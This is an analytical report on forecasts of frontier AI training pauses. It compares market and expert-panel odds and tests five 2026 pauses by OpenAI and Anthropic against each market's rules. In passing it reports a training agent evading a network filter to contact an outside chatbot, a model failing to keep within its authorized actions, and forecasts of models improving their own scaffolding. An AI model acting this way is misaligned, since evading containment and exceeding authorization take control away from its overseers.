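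Under the market's rules, a company that stopped a training run because the law required it would not count. The market's creator notes that complying with regulation is not a safety-motivated pause, and that the RAISE Act, a New York law on AI safety, takes effect on the day of the market's deadline.

### Anthropic by the end of October

The post that gives Polymarket's 40% price reads in full, "40% chance Anthropic pauses AI training by end of month." The 24/7 Wall St. article that includes the post adds no resolution criteria. It describes the event as a halt to model training and warns that a pause "of any duration" would hurt chip suppliers, but that comment is for investors and would not affect how the market is settled.

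Without the market's rules, we can't tell which level of halt the 40% refers to. Anthropic had already stopped some of its RL earlier in the year, so 40% in three weeks is unsurprising if another stop of that kind was enough, but very high if all training had to stop. The post doesn't specify a safety motive or a public announcement, though the actual rules may have required both. It is safest to quote the 40% as the odds that Polymarket would rule that Anthropic had paused training by 31 October, and not to compare it with the Kalshi or Metaculus figures. Anthropic's pretraining delay, which Amodei made public on 30 November, began after that deadline.

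A saved copy of a contract's rules may become outdated, because Polymarket can add to them. Fanpage.it's *Polymarket ha fatto arrabbiare chi ha scommesso sull'arrivo di Claude Mythos* describes a contract on when Anthropic would release a model called Claude Mythos. Traders had staked nearly $3 million on it. On 9 June 2026, shortly after Anthropic released Fable, a more limited model from the same family, the market's operators added that any model Anthropic officially described as "Mythos-class" would count. This angered traders who had bet on other dates. Anyone who records a Polymarket price should save the rules as they stood that day and check for additions before the contract settles.

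Other markets on Anthropic have drawn far more money than Kalshi's pause contract. CNA's *Prediction market bets set the tone for Anthropic's much-awaited IPO* reports that Polymarket's contract on when the company would list its shares had drawn $6 million by 28 October, and one on its market value about $3 million. The listing contract's total was about 220 times the larger of the two totals for Kalshi's pause contract. The volume on the October pause market could be anywhere between those two amounts.

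### Several companies at once

No question in this group directly covers a level 3 halt. The nearest is Metaculus' *Will three or more Frontier AI Labs issue a joint statement committing* (2023), which opened in May, two months after the pause letter. It covers a joint statement "committing to constrain their AI's capabilities" before 2026. A copy of the page from 14 November 2025 shows a community prediction of 10% from 58 forecasters, with a range of 5% to 17.2%. The same copy shows the pause question still at 2.5%, its level in June, so the 10% may date from the middle of the year.

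Forecasters gave higher odds to three companies acting together than to one company pausing. This may be because the joint question requires only a commitment on paper, so the 10% mostly reflects whether companies will sign something. Three companies could promise never to build models that copy themselves onto other computers, for example, and still carry out every training run they had planned.

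Other forecasts about cooperation concern events even less like a halt. In autumn 2024, Manifold's odds were 62% that OpenAI would announce by 2027 that it was cooperating with DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta or Google to ease the race between them. Metaculus puts the chance at 16% that every frontier company will be working with at least one other on alignment or safety research on 1 January 2030. That condition is hard to meet because a single company working alone would resolve the question as No.

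The odds that a single company pauses set an upper limit on the odds that all the leading companies do, because a joint stop requires each of them to stop its largest runs. If 2.5% was a fair estimate in June 2025 of the chance that at least one of three companies would announce such a pause by the end of the year, the chance that all three would was no higher. Kalshi's 13% is likewise a very loose upper limit for 2026.

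Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, suggests AI forecasting systems as another way to fill the gap. He complains that prediction markets and Metaculus offer only "a small sample of general-interest questions" and that their resolution criteria cause constant trouble. He argues that AI systems now match or beat the best humans on standard questions, and that someone can put any question to them, including a carefully worded one about a joint pause. He also warns that researchers still have to learn how far this accuracy carries over to less standard questions. A joint halt has no precedent in the industry, so an AI system's estimate of its odds deserves a wide range.

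### Contracts that ran into November and December 2026

Kalshi's contract and Manifold's markets on OpenAI's research and on large technology companies all have deadlines at the end of 2026. Unless the platforms resolved them early, they were still open when Amodei announced Anthropic's delay. Their latest readings date from June 2026, autumn 2024 and May 2026 respectively, before any of the year's announced pauses, so they can't be used as December prices.

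| Question | Deadline | Odds | Date of reading | Size | Least that could count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of three companies pauses all runs above a certain size (Metaculus) | End of 2025 | 0.1% | 2 November 2025 | 133 forecasters | A one-day pause of the largest run |
| The same (Manifold) | End of 2025 | 4% | 23 February 2025 | 59 traders, about 14,000 mana | The same |
| One of four companies pauses any research, training or development (Kalshi) | End of 2026 | 13% | 8 June 2026 | $5,019 or $27,258 | One paused project |
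| OpenAI pauses capabilities research (Manifold) | End of 2026 | 16% | Autumn 2024 | Not given | Rules not given |
| Large technology company pauses or limits AI development (Manifold) | End of 2026 | 25% | 9 May 2026 | 3 traders, 120 mana | A delayed product |
| Anthropic pauses AI training (Polymarket) | 31 October 2026 | 40% | 10 October 2026 | Not given | Rules not given |
| Three companies commit to constrain capabilities (Metaculus) | End of 2025 | 10% | Copy of 14 November 2025 | 58 forecasters | A signed statement |

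Someone writing a new question after the November announcement could avoid most of these problems by asking whether Anthropic will say by 28 February 2027 that it has begun pretraining its next model. That question would name one company, one stage of training and one date, and it would avoid the word "pause". The date falls after January, and according to UNN, Amodei said that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by then.

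### Why a company pause is likelier than a binding halt

A company's leaders can pause a training run for a few days on their own and restart it when they like, while a binding halt needs a legislature or several governments. If four companies each have a 5% chance of pausing and decide independently, the chance that at least one pauses is 18.5%. One route to a Yes on Manifold's moratorium market requires the United States, China, the European Union and the United Kingdom all to adopt the policy. Even if each had a 50% chance of doing so, the chance of all four would be 0.5⁴, or about 6%, again assuming independence. The real gap should be narrower, because governments that follow one another's lead would raise the 6% and companies that pause together would lower the 18.5%.

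The forecasts only partly support ranking a company pause as more likely than a moratorium. Manifold's 23% for a moratorium by the end of 2033 implies a hazard rate of 3.4% a year, far below the 25% a year for Kalshi's pause contract. But the Metaculus question on all the largest runs implied 4% to 5% a year for most of the time it was open, barely above the rate for the moratorium. Company pauses therefore seem more likely mostly because some of the contracts require so little to resolve yes. At least one legal measure also had higher odds than a company pause. On 3 June 2026, ClearMarket showed Kalshi's contract on a federal AI law at 17% and its pause contract at 10%.

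The length of the halt may matter more than who imposes it. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes Amodei's view that six weeks is "very substantial" when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. UNN attributes Anthropic's 14-day wait on using new models to the same competitive pressure, since Amodei himself had recommended 60 to 90 days. A company that stopped alone for a year could expect its rivals to pass it, whereas a law or treaty would hold them back too. So for a halt of a year or more, a binding one could well be more likely than a voluntary one. None of the company questions with published rules sets a minimum length, so their odds mostly reflect the chance of a short pause.

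## What superforecasters and expert panels have estimated

Expert panels and superforecasters have so far mostly published forecasts about measures similar to a halt, such as a cap on computing power or a ban on releasing a finished model, or about what would follow a halt.

### Limits on computing power

In spring 2023, soon after the pause letter, Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute held a two-day workshop with about 20 people. Some were experts on AI or AI policy, and the others were Metaculus' Pro Forecasters. *AI Risk & Policy Forecasts from Metaculus & FLI's AI Pathways Workshop* (Aldred, 2023) reports that the organizers wrote four scenarios for the world in 2030 and asked the experts which developments would push events toward each one. They then wrote questions about American policies and agreements between companies that might affect those developments. Small teams, each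 with at least one Pro Forecaster, estimated the probabilities. On average, five or six people answered each question, and the odds below are medians.

| Event | Deadline | Odds | Would it stop training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on computing capacity | By 2027 | 15% | Only if the limit is below the size of planned runs |
| Compulsory reporting of large training runs | By 2026 | 15% | No |
| Enforced firmware updates that track how chips are used | By 2028 | 7% | No |
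| A policy restricting access to models through programming interfaces | By 2027 | 7% | No |
| That policy plus export controls on language models | By 2027 | 5% | No |
| US–China treaty requiring mutual transparency over large training runs | By 2030 | 16% | No |
| Three of the largest companies commit jointly to constrain development or deployment | Before 2027 | 50% | Not necessarily |

The limit on computing capacity is the only one of these that comes near a level 4 halt. The 15% estimate for it implies a hazard of about 4.5% a year, similar to the rate on Metaculus in 2024 and early 2025 for a company pausing all its largest runs. Aldred doesn't define the limit any further, so a cap far above any planned run might have counted.

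Participants thought policies like these lacked political support in 2023. They gave compulsory reporting only a 15% chance, although President Biden's executive order required it five months later. Aldred asks readers to treat the numbers as having "low to moderate resilience", meaning new information or a different five people could easily have changed them.

The workshop's 16% estimate for a transparency treaty is close to Metaculus's July 2025 forecast of 19% that by 2030 the United States and China would be party to a treaty that "controls or monitors" AI development. The Metaculus condition is broader, so its odds should be a little higher.

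The workshop's 50% for a joint statement roughly agrees with Metaculus, which showed 10% in June 2025 for a similar statement before 2026. The workshop's deadline was more than three and a half years away, while the Metaculus question had six months left. The two forecasts imply constant hazard rates of 19% and 21% a year, respectively.

### Restrictions on releasing a model

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a more recent estimate from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), whose members answer a new set of questions about AI roughly every month. Besides experts, the panel's early surveys included 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. In the survey of 19 May to 10 June 2026, the median expert and the median superforecaster each gave a 50% chance that by 2030 the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would,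 for safety reasons, restrict a new AI system's first release to the public.

Among the experts, the median chance of such a restriction was 25% by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. This implies an annual hazard of ln(0.75/0.50)/2, or about 20%, from 2028 to 2030, and about 17% from 2030 to 2034. Both are at least five times the 3.4% a year implied by Manifold's 23% chance of an international moratorium.

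Panelists who expected an early restriction saw Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model as a sign that dangerous capabilities had arrived. They also pointed to powers under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act that would take effect in August 2026. Those who expected a later restriction argued that governments have less need to act when companies restrain themselves, and that they usually regulate how people use a product instead of blocking its release.

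The condition does not concern training, and it also excludes restrictions on models that have already been released. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered the suspension of all foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Forecasting Research Institute did not count the order because Anthropic had already released both models.

### What an accident would change

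The workshop participants repeatedly discussed the idea of a warning shot, an accident alarming enough to win support for policies that politicians would otherwise ignore. They estimated a 30% chance that by 2025 the US would limit the computing power allowed in training runs if a "moderate AI catastrophe" happened first, and a 10% chance if it did not.

Despite the name, a disaster could meet the definition without killing anyone. It had only to prompt a public statement of concern from a head of state, foreign minister or other senior official of one of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. Participants thought this 80% likely by 2030. If the risk was constant over time, the chance of such an event by the start of 2025 was about 30%, and the overall chance of limits on computing power by then was

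0.30 × 30% + 0.70 × 10% = 16%.

That is slightly more than the 15% for limits by 2027, although a later deadline cannot lower the odds. The two questions may have defined the limits differently, or separate teams may have answered them without comparing results. Either way, a difference of a few percentage points between workshop forecasts means very little.

LEAP's panelists considered a much worse accident, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance by 2050, and a one-in-four chance of happening by 2031 if it happens at all. Multiplying the two gives roughly 16% by 2031. The median superforecaster's 70% gives about 18%. The chance of an accident around 2030 could therefore be 80% or 16% depending on the definition, so a forecast that an accident will bring about a halt needs to specify how bad the accident must be.

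One workshop team described how an accident might lead to a level 5 halt. In its story, terrorists use an AI system in 2026 to blackmail politicians in several countries. The United States then leads efforts toward a treaty banning training runs above about 10²⁸ arithmetic operations. China resists at first but signs because its access to AI chips depends on signing. The story illustrates one of the four scenarios for 2030, and Aldred gives no probability for it.

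More than 70% of foreign-policy experts surveyed by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, thought a serious AI accident would make international governance more coherent, and only 9% expected it to make little difference (Brandt and Segal, *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*). The survey collected 362 responses between 30 April and 16 June 2026. Most respondents were based in North America, and 39% of those who rated their own knowledge said they were familiar with the technical side of AI.

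Brandt and Segal also report a median score of 29 out of 100 for how coherent AI governance will be in 2035, where 100 means that all major countries follow common rules with enforcement. The score is not a 29% chance of a treaty, because someone certain that governance would end up halfway between chaos and common rules would answer 50 even if they thought a binding treaty was impossible. The council asked what a binding treaty would change, but Brandt and Segal give no probability of one. Respondents named an agreement between the United States and China as the most likely route to a wider binding deal, but more than half thought a conflict between the two would fragment governance.

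### What would follow from a halt

In 2023, Samotsvety, a team of forecasters, estimated the consequences of a halt, assuming one would happen. According to Manifund, a site where donors fund charitable projects, they considered two policies. The first was the pause letter's six-month moratorium on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. The second was a treaty that would ban large training runs, dismantle large clusters of AI chips and help countries cooperate on AI safety. A later draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), borrowed some of its principles from this one, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention.

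Manifund's description contains no figures for the effects of the two policies or for the chance that governments would adopt them. Tolga Bilge, the team member who sought the funding, offered to share the forecasts by email. One donor, Marcus Abramovitch, supported the project but wondered how much anyone can forecast such questions, rather than guess and attach numbers to make the guesses seem credible.

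A conditional forecast of this kind has two parts: the chance of some outcome if the halt happens, a, and the chance if it doesn't, b. Neither says how likely the halt is. But if the same forecaster also gives an overall chance of the outcome, u, the probability of the halt, p, follows from it:

u = pa + (1 − p)b, and therefore p = (b − u)/(b − a).

If a forecaster gives a catastrophe a 6% chance with a pause, 11% without one, and 10% overall, the implied probability of a pause is p = (11 − 10)/(11 − 6), or 20%. Raising the overall forecast by just half a percentage point, to 10.5%, halves p to 10%. The formula is therefore better for checking whether someone's forecasts are consistent than for extracting odds of a halt from a panel's medians.

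Reading the gap between a and b as the effect of the halt is also risky, because governments would be more likely to stop training after something frightening had happened. A forecaster might believe that a pause reduces danger and still give a higher chance of catastrophe if one occurs, because a pause would suggest that AI had turned out to be dangerous.

The workshop participants also made conditional forecasts about "agentized" language models, which run inside software that lets them carry out a series of steps. They worried that these models might learn to improve that software. They gave this form of self-improvement a 90% chance if models could freely send requests to themselves through their own programming interfaces, 67% if policy restricted such requests, and still 60% if the government also made it illegal to publish the most powerful models openly.

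They also expected a limit on computing power to raise the chance that more than ten developers would be at the frontier in 2030, from 51% to 68%. The leaders could no longer pull ahead by using more chips, so others would catch up. More competitors might make the race fiercer, but the research team thought the slowdown from the limit would probably matter more.

By contrast, 43% of the Council on Foreign Relations' respondents thought a binding treaty would concentrate frontier AI in fewer hands. Brandt and Segal suggest that these people were thinking of nuclear arms control, where treaties restrict who may have the weapons at all. The two predictions can both be right, because a treaty that let everyone train up to the same limit would help smaller developers, while one that licensed only a few developers would shut them out.

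If AI progress by 2030 is slow, the median LEAP expert sees a 2% chance by 2100 of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people within five years. If progress is rapid, the chance is 10%. The difference doesn't measure the effect of a halt, because progress could also be slow if the technology gets harder while training continues. The slow scenario also may not be very slow. The Forecasting Research Institute describes it as a world where AI is only a capable assistant to human workers, while *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) argues that its full wording amounts to AGI or something close to it by the end of 2030. AI remains widely useful on either reading, so the 2% isn't an estimate of the risk if training had stopped in 2026.

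### Panels that asked about other things

Most of the Forecasting Research Institute's published work on AI has estimated how dangerous the technology is and when it will arrive. For one study, which ran from May 2022 to October 2023, the institute recruited 21 AI experts and a group of skilled general forecasters. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) had the experts build diagrams of events, with probabilities that change depending on which earlier events occur, to find the questions whose answers would most inform forecasts on a final question. According to Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), that final question was whether AI will cause the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100. Among the questions that Manifold reprints, the closest to a halt is whether anyone will shut down an AI system before 2050 because it seeks power, but a company could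 do that and immediately start training a replacement.

The institute also brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk to find the questions that would most change their minds. Those most worried about AI mainly chose questions about alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), according to *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. The skeptics wanted to see whether AI would develop lethal technologies or show other harmful abilities. A question about a halt would be less useful in settling their disagreement, because a halt could happen whichever side was right.

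In August 2025, METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, published a pilot survey it had run with the institute (METR, 2025). Eight experts and ten superforecasters estimated the chance that AI progress would speed up enough for some two-year period before 2029 to match the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. An early and lasting halt would rule out such an acceleration, so in principle these estimates reflect the chance of a halt. METR reports no separate question about that chance, though one participant expected AI to surpass people at coding "barring some broader" disruption.

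The pilot also shows how much an estimate can depend on who is asked. For each of four extreme events, such as a disaster on the scale of COVID, the superforecasters' median was below 0.5% and the experts' above 18%. The 2023 workshop combined its experts and Pro Forecasters into a single median. Only five or six people answered, so if the two groups disagreed as sharply about limits on computing power, the 15% may mostly reflect how many of each were on the team.

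The date of a forecast matters too. Early in 2026, the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* showed a consensus probability of 5% for a new security agreement in the Middle East and North Africa by that June, down 8 percentage points from about two months earlier. A treaty question on the same site could move just as quickly. LEAP is another place to look for a treaty question, since the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) mentions an earlier set of questions on security and geopolitics.

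### Timelines that leave out a halt

A long halt would delay AGI, so forecasts of when AGI will arrive can reflect the odds of a halt, depending on what the forecaster assumed. In the institute's 2022 forecasting tournament, between 27 and 32 superforecasters estimated when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* gives their median as 1% by 2030, 20.5% by 2050 and 74.8% by 2100. The question did not exclude a halt, so the remaining 25.2% covers every way the answer could be no in 2100, including a permanent ban, technical failure and Bostrom declining to say that AGI exists. The superforecasters' odds of a halt that prevents AGI for the rest of the century can therefore be at most about 25%, but the forecast puts no limit on their odds of a shorter halt.

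Other timelines are conditional on there being no halt. The AI Futures Project, a research non-profit known for its scenario *AI 2027*, assumes in its 2026 forecasts that AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible. A date based on that assumption estimates how soon AGI could arrive, and it stays the same however likely the forecaster thinks a halt is. To predict when AGI will arrive, the reader has to factor in the odds of a halt. For example, if a no-halt forecast gives a 50% chance of AGI by 2032, and the reader sees a 20% chance of a halt long enough to rule that out, the chance of AGI by 2032 is 0.80 × 50%, or 40%.

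Forecasters who explain their reasoning may also focus on the technology. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the arguments for a long gap between AGI and superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) include shortages of computing power, a lack of suitable training data and the uneven abilities of AI systems. These might slow progress even if everyone wanted it to continue.

The AI Futures Project has also called for the slowdown that its forecasts leave out. Axios' *First look* (2026) covers a July essay in which six authors, including the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, propose delaying superintelligence to 2040 by slowing research, making AI companies more transparent and spreading power among more companies and countries. That date is a goal, so it does not belong among the group's predictions. Averaging it with the group's no-halt dates would give a year that the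 authors neither expect nor recommend.

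## Whether partial and voluntary slowdowns count

Between August and November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic made five decisions to slow their work on frontier models. All five were voluntary and none stopped that work entirely, so a forecaster has to check whether each one meets a given question's rules.

### How to judge an event

Whether an event counts depends first on the rules as they stood when it happened, including the dates they cover. An event outside those dates cannot count, however well it fits otherwise. Six further tests apply to events within those dates.

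1. Who acted? Some questions name companies and others describe them by size. A pause at Meta would do nothing for Kalshi's contract, which names four other companies.
2. What stopped? A company can separately stop pretraining, RL training, research, safety testing, its staff's use of a finished model, or a release. Find the noun in the rule and see whether it covers the activity that stopped.
3. How much of it stopped? The words that matter here are small ones such as "any" and "all".
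4. For how long? If the rules set no minimum, a day is enough.
5. For what stated reason? A pause caused by a shortage of chips fails a rule that requires a safety reason.
6. Which source has to confirm it, and by when?

An event that clearly fails one test doesn't count, even if it passes the other five. If it fails none but one or more are unclear, the case is arguable. Each unclear test lowers the chance of a Yes. If two are unclear and each has a 70% chance of being passed, the chance of a Yes is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%, assuming the two are independent.

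### The five cases

OpenAI announced its two-week RL pause on 18 August, after the break-in at Hugging Face, and held back its largest planned RL run until 28 August. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) fairly describes this as a pause in "parts of" OpenAI's frontier-model development.

Anthropic's 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, described a pause of several weeks in its higher-risk RL environments. An RL environment is a simulated setting, such as a computer network or a set of programming tasks, in which a model practices and earns rewards. A company can stop using some environments and keep training the same model in others, so this kind of pause can happen without stopping any training run.

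Both August decisions came after the AI workers' open letter asking for Washington's help with a slowdown. Fortune (2026) reports that some people in the industry saw the pauses as a direct result of the letter, and that the two companies seemed to be competing to look attentive to safety without losing customers. If they had mixed motives, that would matter little under a rule that depends on the reason a company cites, but it could matter under Kalshi's rule, which requires a pause "for safety reasons".

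OpenAI's September pause began on the 20th, after an agent in a training run got around a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run. It also decided to "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, in a statement that the Press Trust of India quoted. The grammar leaves the scope unclear:

- If "with tool-use" applies only to inference, OpenAI paused all training of those models, including any pretraining.
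- If it applies to all three activities, OpenAI paused only training in which the model uses tools. That would include much of RL but not pretraining, which involves no tools.

OpenAI did not mention pretraining when it ended the pause. This fits the narrower reading slightly better, but it could also mean that the company had no pretraining run under way.

On 28 September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorized to do. Shelving a release doesn't stop training, and might lead to more if OpenAI retrains the model to fix the problem.

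Anthropic's delay, announced on 30 November, moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January 2027, while smaller-scale research continued. Amodei said that no particular incident or concern prompted the decision, according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI. He wanted Anthropic to improve its security and its models' alignment, and "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety".

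### The cases against the rules

The Metaculus column below shows how the wording of question 21270 would apply to the five events if the question were still open. The column is hypothetical because the question's deadline passed before any of the events happened. The Manifold column is for the question *Will a major tech company publicly pause or limit AI development*.

| Event | Metaculus: one of three companies pauses all runs above a certain size | Kalshi: one of four companies pauses any research, training or development | Polymarket: Anthropic pauses AI training by 31 October | Manifold: a large technology company pauses or limits AI development |
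|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's RL pause, August | Hypothetical: arguable. The largest RL run waited, but the pause covered only RL | Yes. OpenAI stopped some training for safety | No. Wrong company | Arguable. Depends on the size test |
| Anthropic's pause of RL environments, August | Hypothetical: no. Anthropic chose what to stop by risk, not size | Yes. Some training stopped, and "any" is enough | No. Too early, judging by the October price | Arguable. Depends on the size test and on how much training stopped |
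| OpenAI's pause of training and tool use, September | Hypothetical: arguable. Pretraining may have continued | Yes. OpenAI stopped some training for safety | No. Wrong company | Arguable. Depends on the size test |
| OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Hypothetical: no. A release is not a training run | Arguable. Counts only if development stopped as well | No. Wrong company | Arguable. A delayed release is enough, but the size test is unclear and OpenAI has to have announced it |
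| Anthropic's pretraining delay, November | Hypothetical: arguable. One run started late | Arguable, closer to yes. Work on the next model slowed but didn't stop | Hypothetical: arguable. It came after the deadline | Yes. Anthropic announced a concrete limit for safety |

These are readings of the rules, not rulings by the platforms.

The Kalshi column has the most Yes entries because of the contract's wording. Kalshi's full terms cover a pause in development or training on "any model", including a pause on all models above a certain parameter count or with "some other constraint". (Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and their count is a common measure of its size.) A company could therefore satisfy the terms by stopping work on one model or on a whole class of them. The least certain Yes is for Anthropic's RL environments. A strict reader could object that if every run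 continued with safer tasks, Anthropic changed how it trained its models without pausing training on any of them. But the terms also cover "any other AI research", and Anthropic halted external cybersecurity evaluations at the same time.

Without the market's rules, the Polymarket column is partly inference. Anthropic had announced its August pause more than five weeks before 10 October. If traders had expected that pause to count, the price on that date should have been close to 100%. It was 40%, so they were presumably waiting for a new pause.

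Most of the cases on Manifold depend on the size test, which a company can pass with a market capitalization of $100 billion. Anthropic could pass this way by the time of its November announcement. WPXI reports that Anthropic's stock-market listing on 19 November raised $81 billion, so the company was worth more than $100 billion unless it sold more than four-fifths of itself. It also met the other conditions, since Amodei gave safety as the reason for the delay and the delay was a concrete action. The delay is therefore the clearest Yes in the Manifold column, although Amodei does not call it a pause.

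The first column also applies to Manifold's copy of the Metaculus question. It is debatable whether either of OpenAI's two training pauses counts for Manifold's market on whether the company will voluntarily pause "capabilities R&D" before 2027, because the title doesn't specify how much has to stop.

### Is delaying a start a pause?

To pause something ordinarily means to interrupt it, and a training run that has not begun can't be interrupted, so on a strict reading Anthropic's delay was not a pause. Amodei's rejection of pausing also helps the case for No. But a company's choice of words shouldn't decide the matter, because a company could then stop every run for a year and avoid a Yes by calling the year a review period.

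A better argument for counting some delays is that a company training nothing more powerful than GPT-4 in March 2023 could have complied with the pause letter only by not starting such training. If delays never counted, a forecaster would have had to say that this company hadn't paused, even if it did exactly what the letter asked. It makes more sense to treat training as a continuing activity, in which one run follows another, and to ask whether the company interrupted it.

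Companies put off training runs for many reasons, including late chips, data that needs cleaning, and bugs. If every late start counted as a pause, a question about pauses would almost certainly resolve to Yes. A company could also announce a delay against a schedule that nobody outside had seen, and it would give up nothing if it had never planned to start earlier.

A delayed start to training should count only if the company had set an earlier date, moved it for safety reasons, and could otherwise have begun on time. Anthropic said it had moved its start from November to January for a safety reason. Its willingness to extend the delay past January also makes this look less like an ordinary schedule change. It is harder for outsiders to check whether Anthropic had the chips and data to start in November.

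Anthropic's delay is closer to a Yes on Kalshi than on Metaculus because the two rules cover different activities. Metaculus' question concerns "training runs", and a run that hasn't started is hard to describe as paused. Kalshi's contract also covers "development", which includes preparing data and testing designs before pretraining begins. Anthropic continued some of that work, so it did not pause development completely, but postponing the main step in developing a model is a fairly natural example of pausing its development.

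OpenAI's largest RL run in August raises the same problem. OpenAI described the run as planned, so holding it until 28 August delayed its start rather than interrupting it. This distinction doesn't affect the Kalshi market, because the two-week pause already satisfied the market's wording. Under a rule that counted only interrupted runs, the hold would not add to those two weeks.

### Does a halt to one kind of training suffice?

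A partial halt counts on Kalshi, where stopping any training is enough. On Metaculus, a company must stop all training above some size limit, so whether a partial halt counts depends on what else the company is running. Suppose it has a pretraining run of 100 units of computing power, an RL run of 40 and several experiments of 5 or less. Stopping only the RL run fails the condition, because any limit low enough to include that run also includes the pretraining run. If the pretraining run had already finished, stopping the RL run would meet the condition, because the company would have stopped everything above, say, 20 units.

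OpenAI's August pause is hard to classify under the Metaculus condition, which requires a company to announce that it is pausing everything "above a certain size". During the two weeks, OpenAI chose what to stop by purpose (models intended for deployment) rather than size. Afterward it let smaller-scale training proceed and held back the largest planned RL run, which is much closer to the condition. If OpenAI had no larger pretraining run under way, the second half of August might have met the condition in substance. But the company described a hold on one run, not a pause on everything above a given size.

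A company can also slow down without stopping any kind of training. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in an essay quoted by Axios that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Amodei likewise wants the industry to slow down, not stop. If a company used half as many chips for a training run and took about twice as long, neither Metaculus' wording nor Kalshi's would clearly cover the slowdown. Manifold's market on large technology companies might, since its criteria include a "meaningful limitation", with a cut in research spending as an example.

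### Settlements and disputes

There is no known ruling or formal dispute over Metaculus 21270, Kalshi's contract or Polymarket's October market.

The Metaculus question most likely resolved to No, because its deadline passed before the first of the 2026 pauses and forecasters had put the odds at 0.1% two months earlier. Manifold's copy would then have resolved to No automatically. Its rules also encourage "trustworthy-ish users" to resolve it before Metaculus does if the outcome is clear, so a resolution on Manifold would not prove that Metaculus had already resolved its own question.

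Polymarket's October market probably also resolved to No. None of Anthropic's three months of disclosures described above reports a new training pause between 10 and 31 October. But without the market's rules, it is hard to exclude a smaller stop that would have counted.

Three of the five events appear to satisfy the wording of Kalshi's contract. If Kalshi had accepted OpenAI's August pause, the contract would have expired early and paid out to holders of Yes. The market page saved by Longterm Wiki lists a projected payout 30 minutes after closing. So if the contract is still trading, Kalshi has not yet accepted any of the pauses. The contract could still resolve to Yes, because Kalshi could still be considering those pauses or could accept a later event.

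Traders on Kalshi might dispute which sources count. The short rules they see, which Solflare reproduces, name only The New York Times, but the full terms also accept releases from the four companies. OpenAI's own post about its August pause is enough under the full terms, while a trader who relied on the short rules might have waited for a newspaper article. ClearMarket lists Kalshi's staff as both proposing and arbitrating the outcome. Unlike Polymarket, Kalshi doesn't have outsiders vote.

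The date a pause is reported could also matter. Kalshi decides the outcome by what its sources have documented when the contract expires, at 10 a.m. Eastern time on 1 January 2027 at the latest, and ignores later revisions. If a company stopped a run on 30 December but nobody reported it until 2 January, the contract would probably resolve to No, even though the pause happened in time.

Something similar happened with a market on when a US government shutdown would end. According to *What to do when prediction markets fail* by a16z crypto, a venture-capital investor in cryptocurrency companies, the market's rules relied on the website of the Office of Personnel Management, a federal agency. President Trump signed the funding bill on 12 November, but the agency did not update its site until the next day, so traders who had correctly picked the 12th lost their bets.

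Three more of a16z crypto's examples would have close parallels in a dispute about a training pause:

- More than $6 million traded on Venezuela's presidential election. The government declared Nicolás Maduro the winner, while the opposition and international observers alleged fraud, so traders had to guess whether official information or credible reporting would prevail. Anthropic's delay could cause the same trouble, since Amodei rejects pausing while UNN's headline calls the delay a "pause".
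- Traders bet over $200 million on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit. Several news outlets described his outfit as one and the market at first resolved to Yes, but holders of the token used to settle disputes reversed the ruling. "Suit" turned out to be about as slippery a word as "pause".
- A market on territory in Ukraine relied on an online map, which someone allegedly edited to change the result. On Kalshi's full terms a company is both the subject of the contract and a source for it, so the person drafting a press release could influence the ruling. Kalshi bars employees of the four companies and The New York Times from trading the contract, along with anyone who has important non-public information about it.

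The most closely related dispute concerns Polymarket's Claude Mythos contract. According to Fanpage.it, the original rules required Anthropic to release Mythos or a model with all the features described in a leak that March. A day after the operators added a "Mythos-class" condition, it was still unclear whom Polymarket would pay. A similar addition to a pause market, such as a note that delayed starts count, could turn a trader's losing position into a winning one overnight, or the reverse.

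On Polymarket, someone who proposes an outcome too early can lose the bond they posted. Polymarket Guide's *All Precedents* explains that when the rules are broad or silent on a technical point, the proposer is often responsible for knowing whether the source's data is preliminary or final. Its example is stock-car racing, where the first published results can change. The same problem could arise in a market on training pauses. OpenAI first gave the length of its August pause as two weeks, then later added that its largest RL run had waited until 28 August. If a market had required a pause of at least 16 days, for example, someone who proposed No based on the first announcement might have been wrong.

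Unclear settlement also changes what a price means. As a16z crypto points out, traders start to price the likely ruling along with the event. Let q be the chance that a platform accepts a pause that has already happened, and r the chance that, if it doesn't, a later event clearly qualifies before the deadline. The chance of a Yes is then

q + (1 − q)r.

If q is 50% and r is 20%, the contract should trade at about 60 cents. Someone who read that price as a 60% chance of a future pause would overstate the chance threefold.

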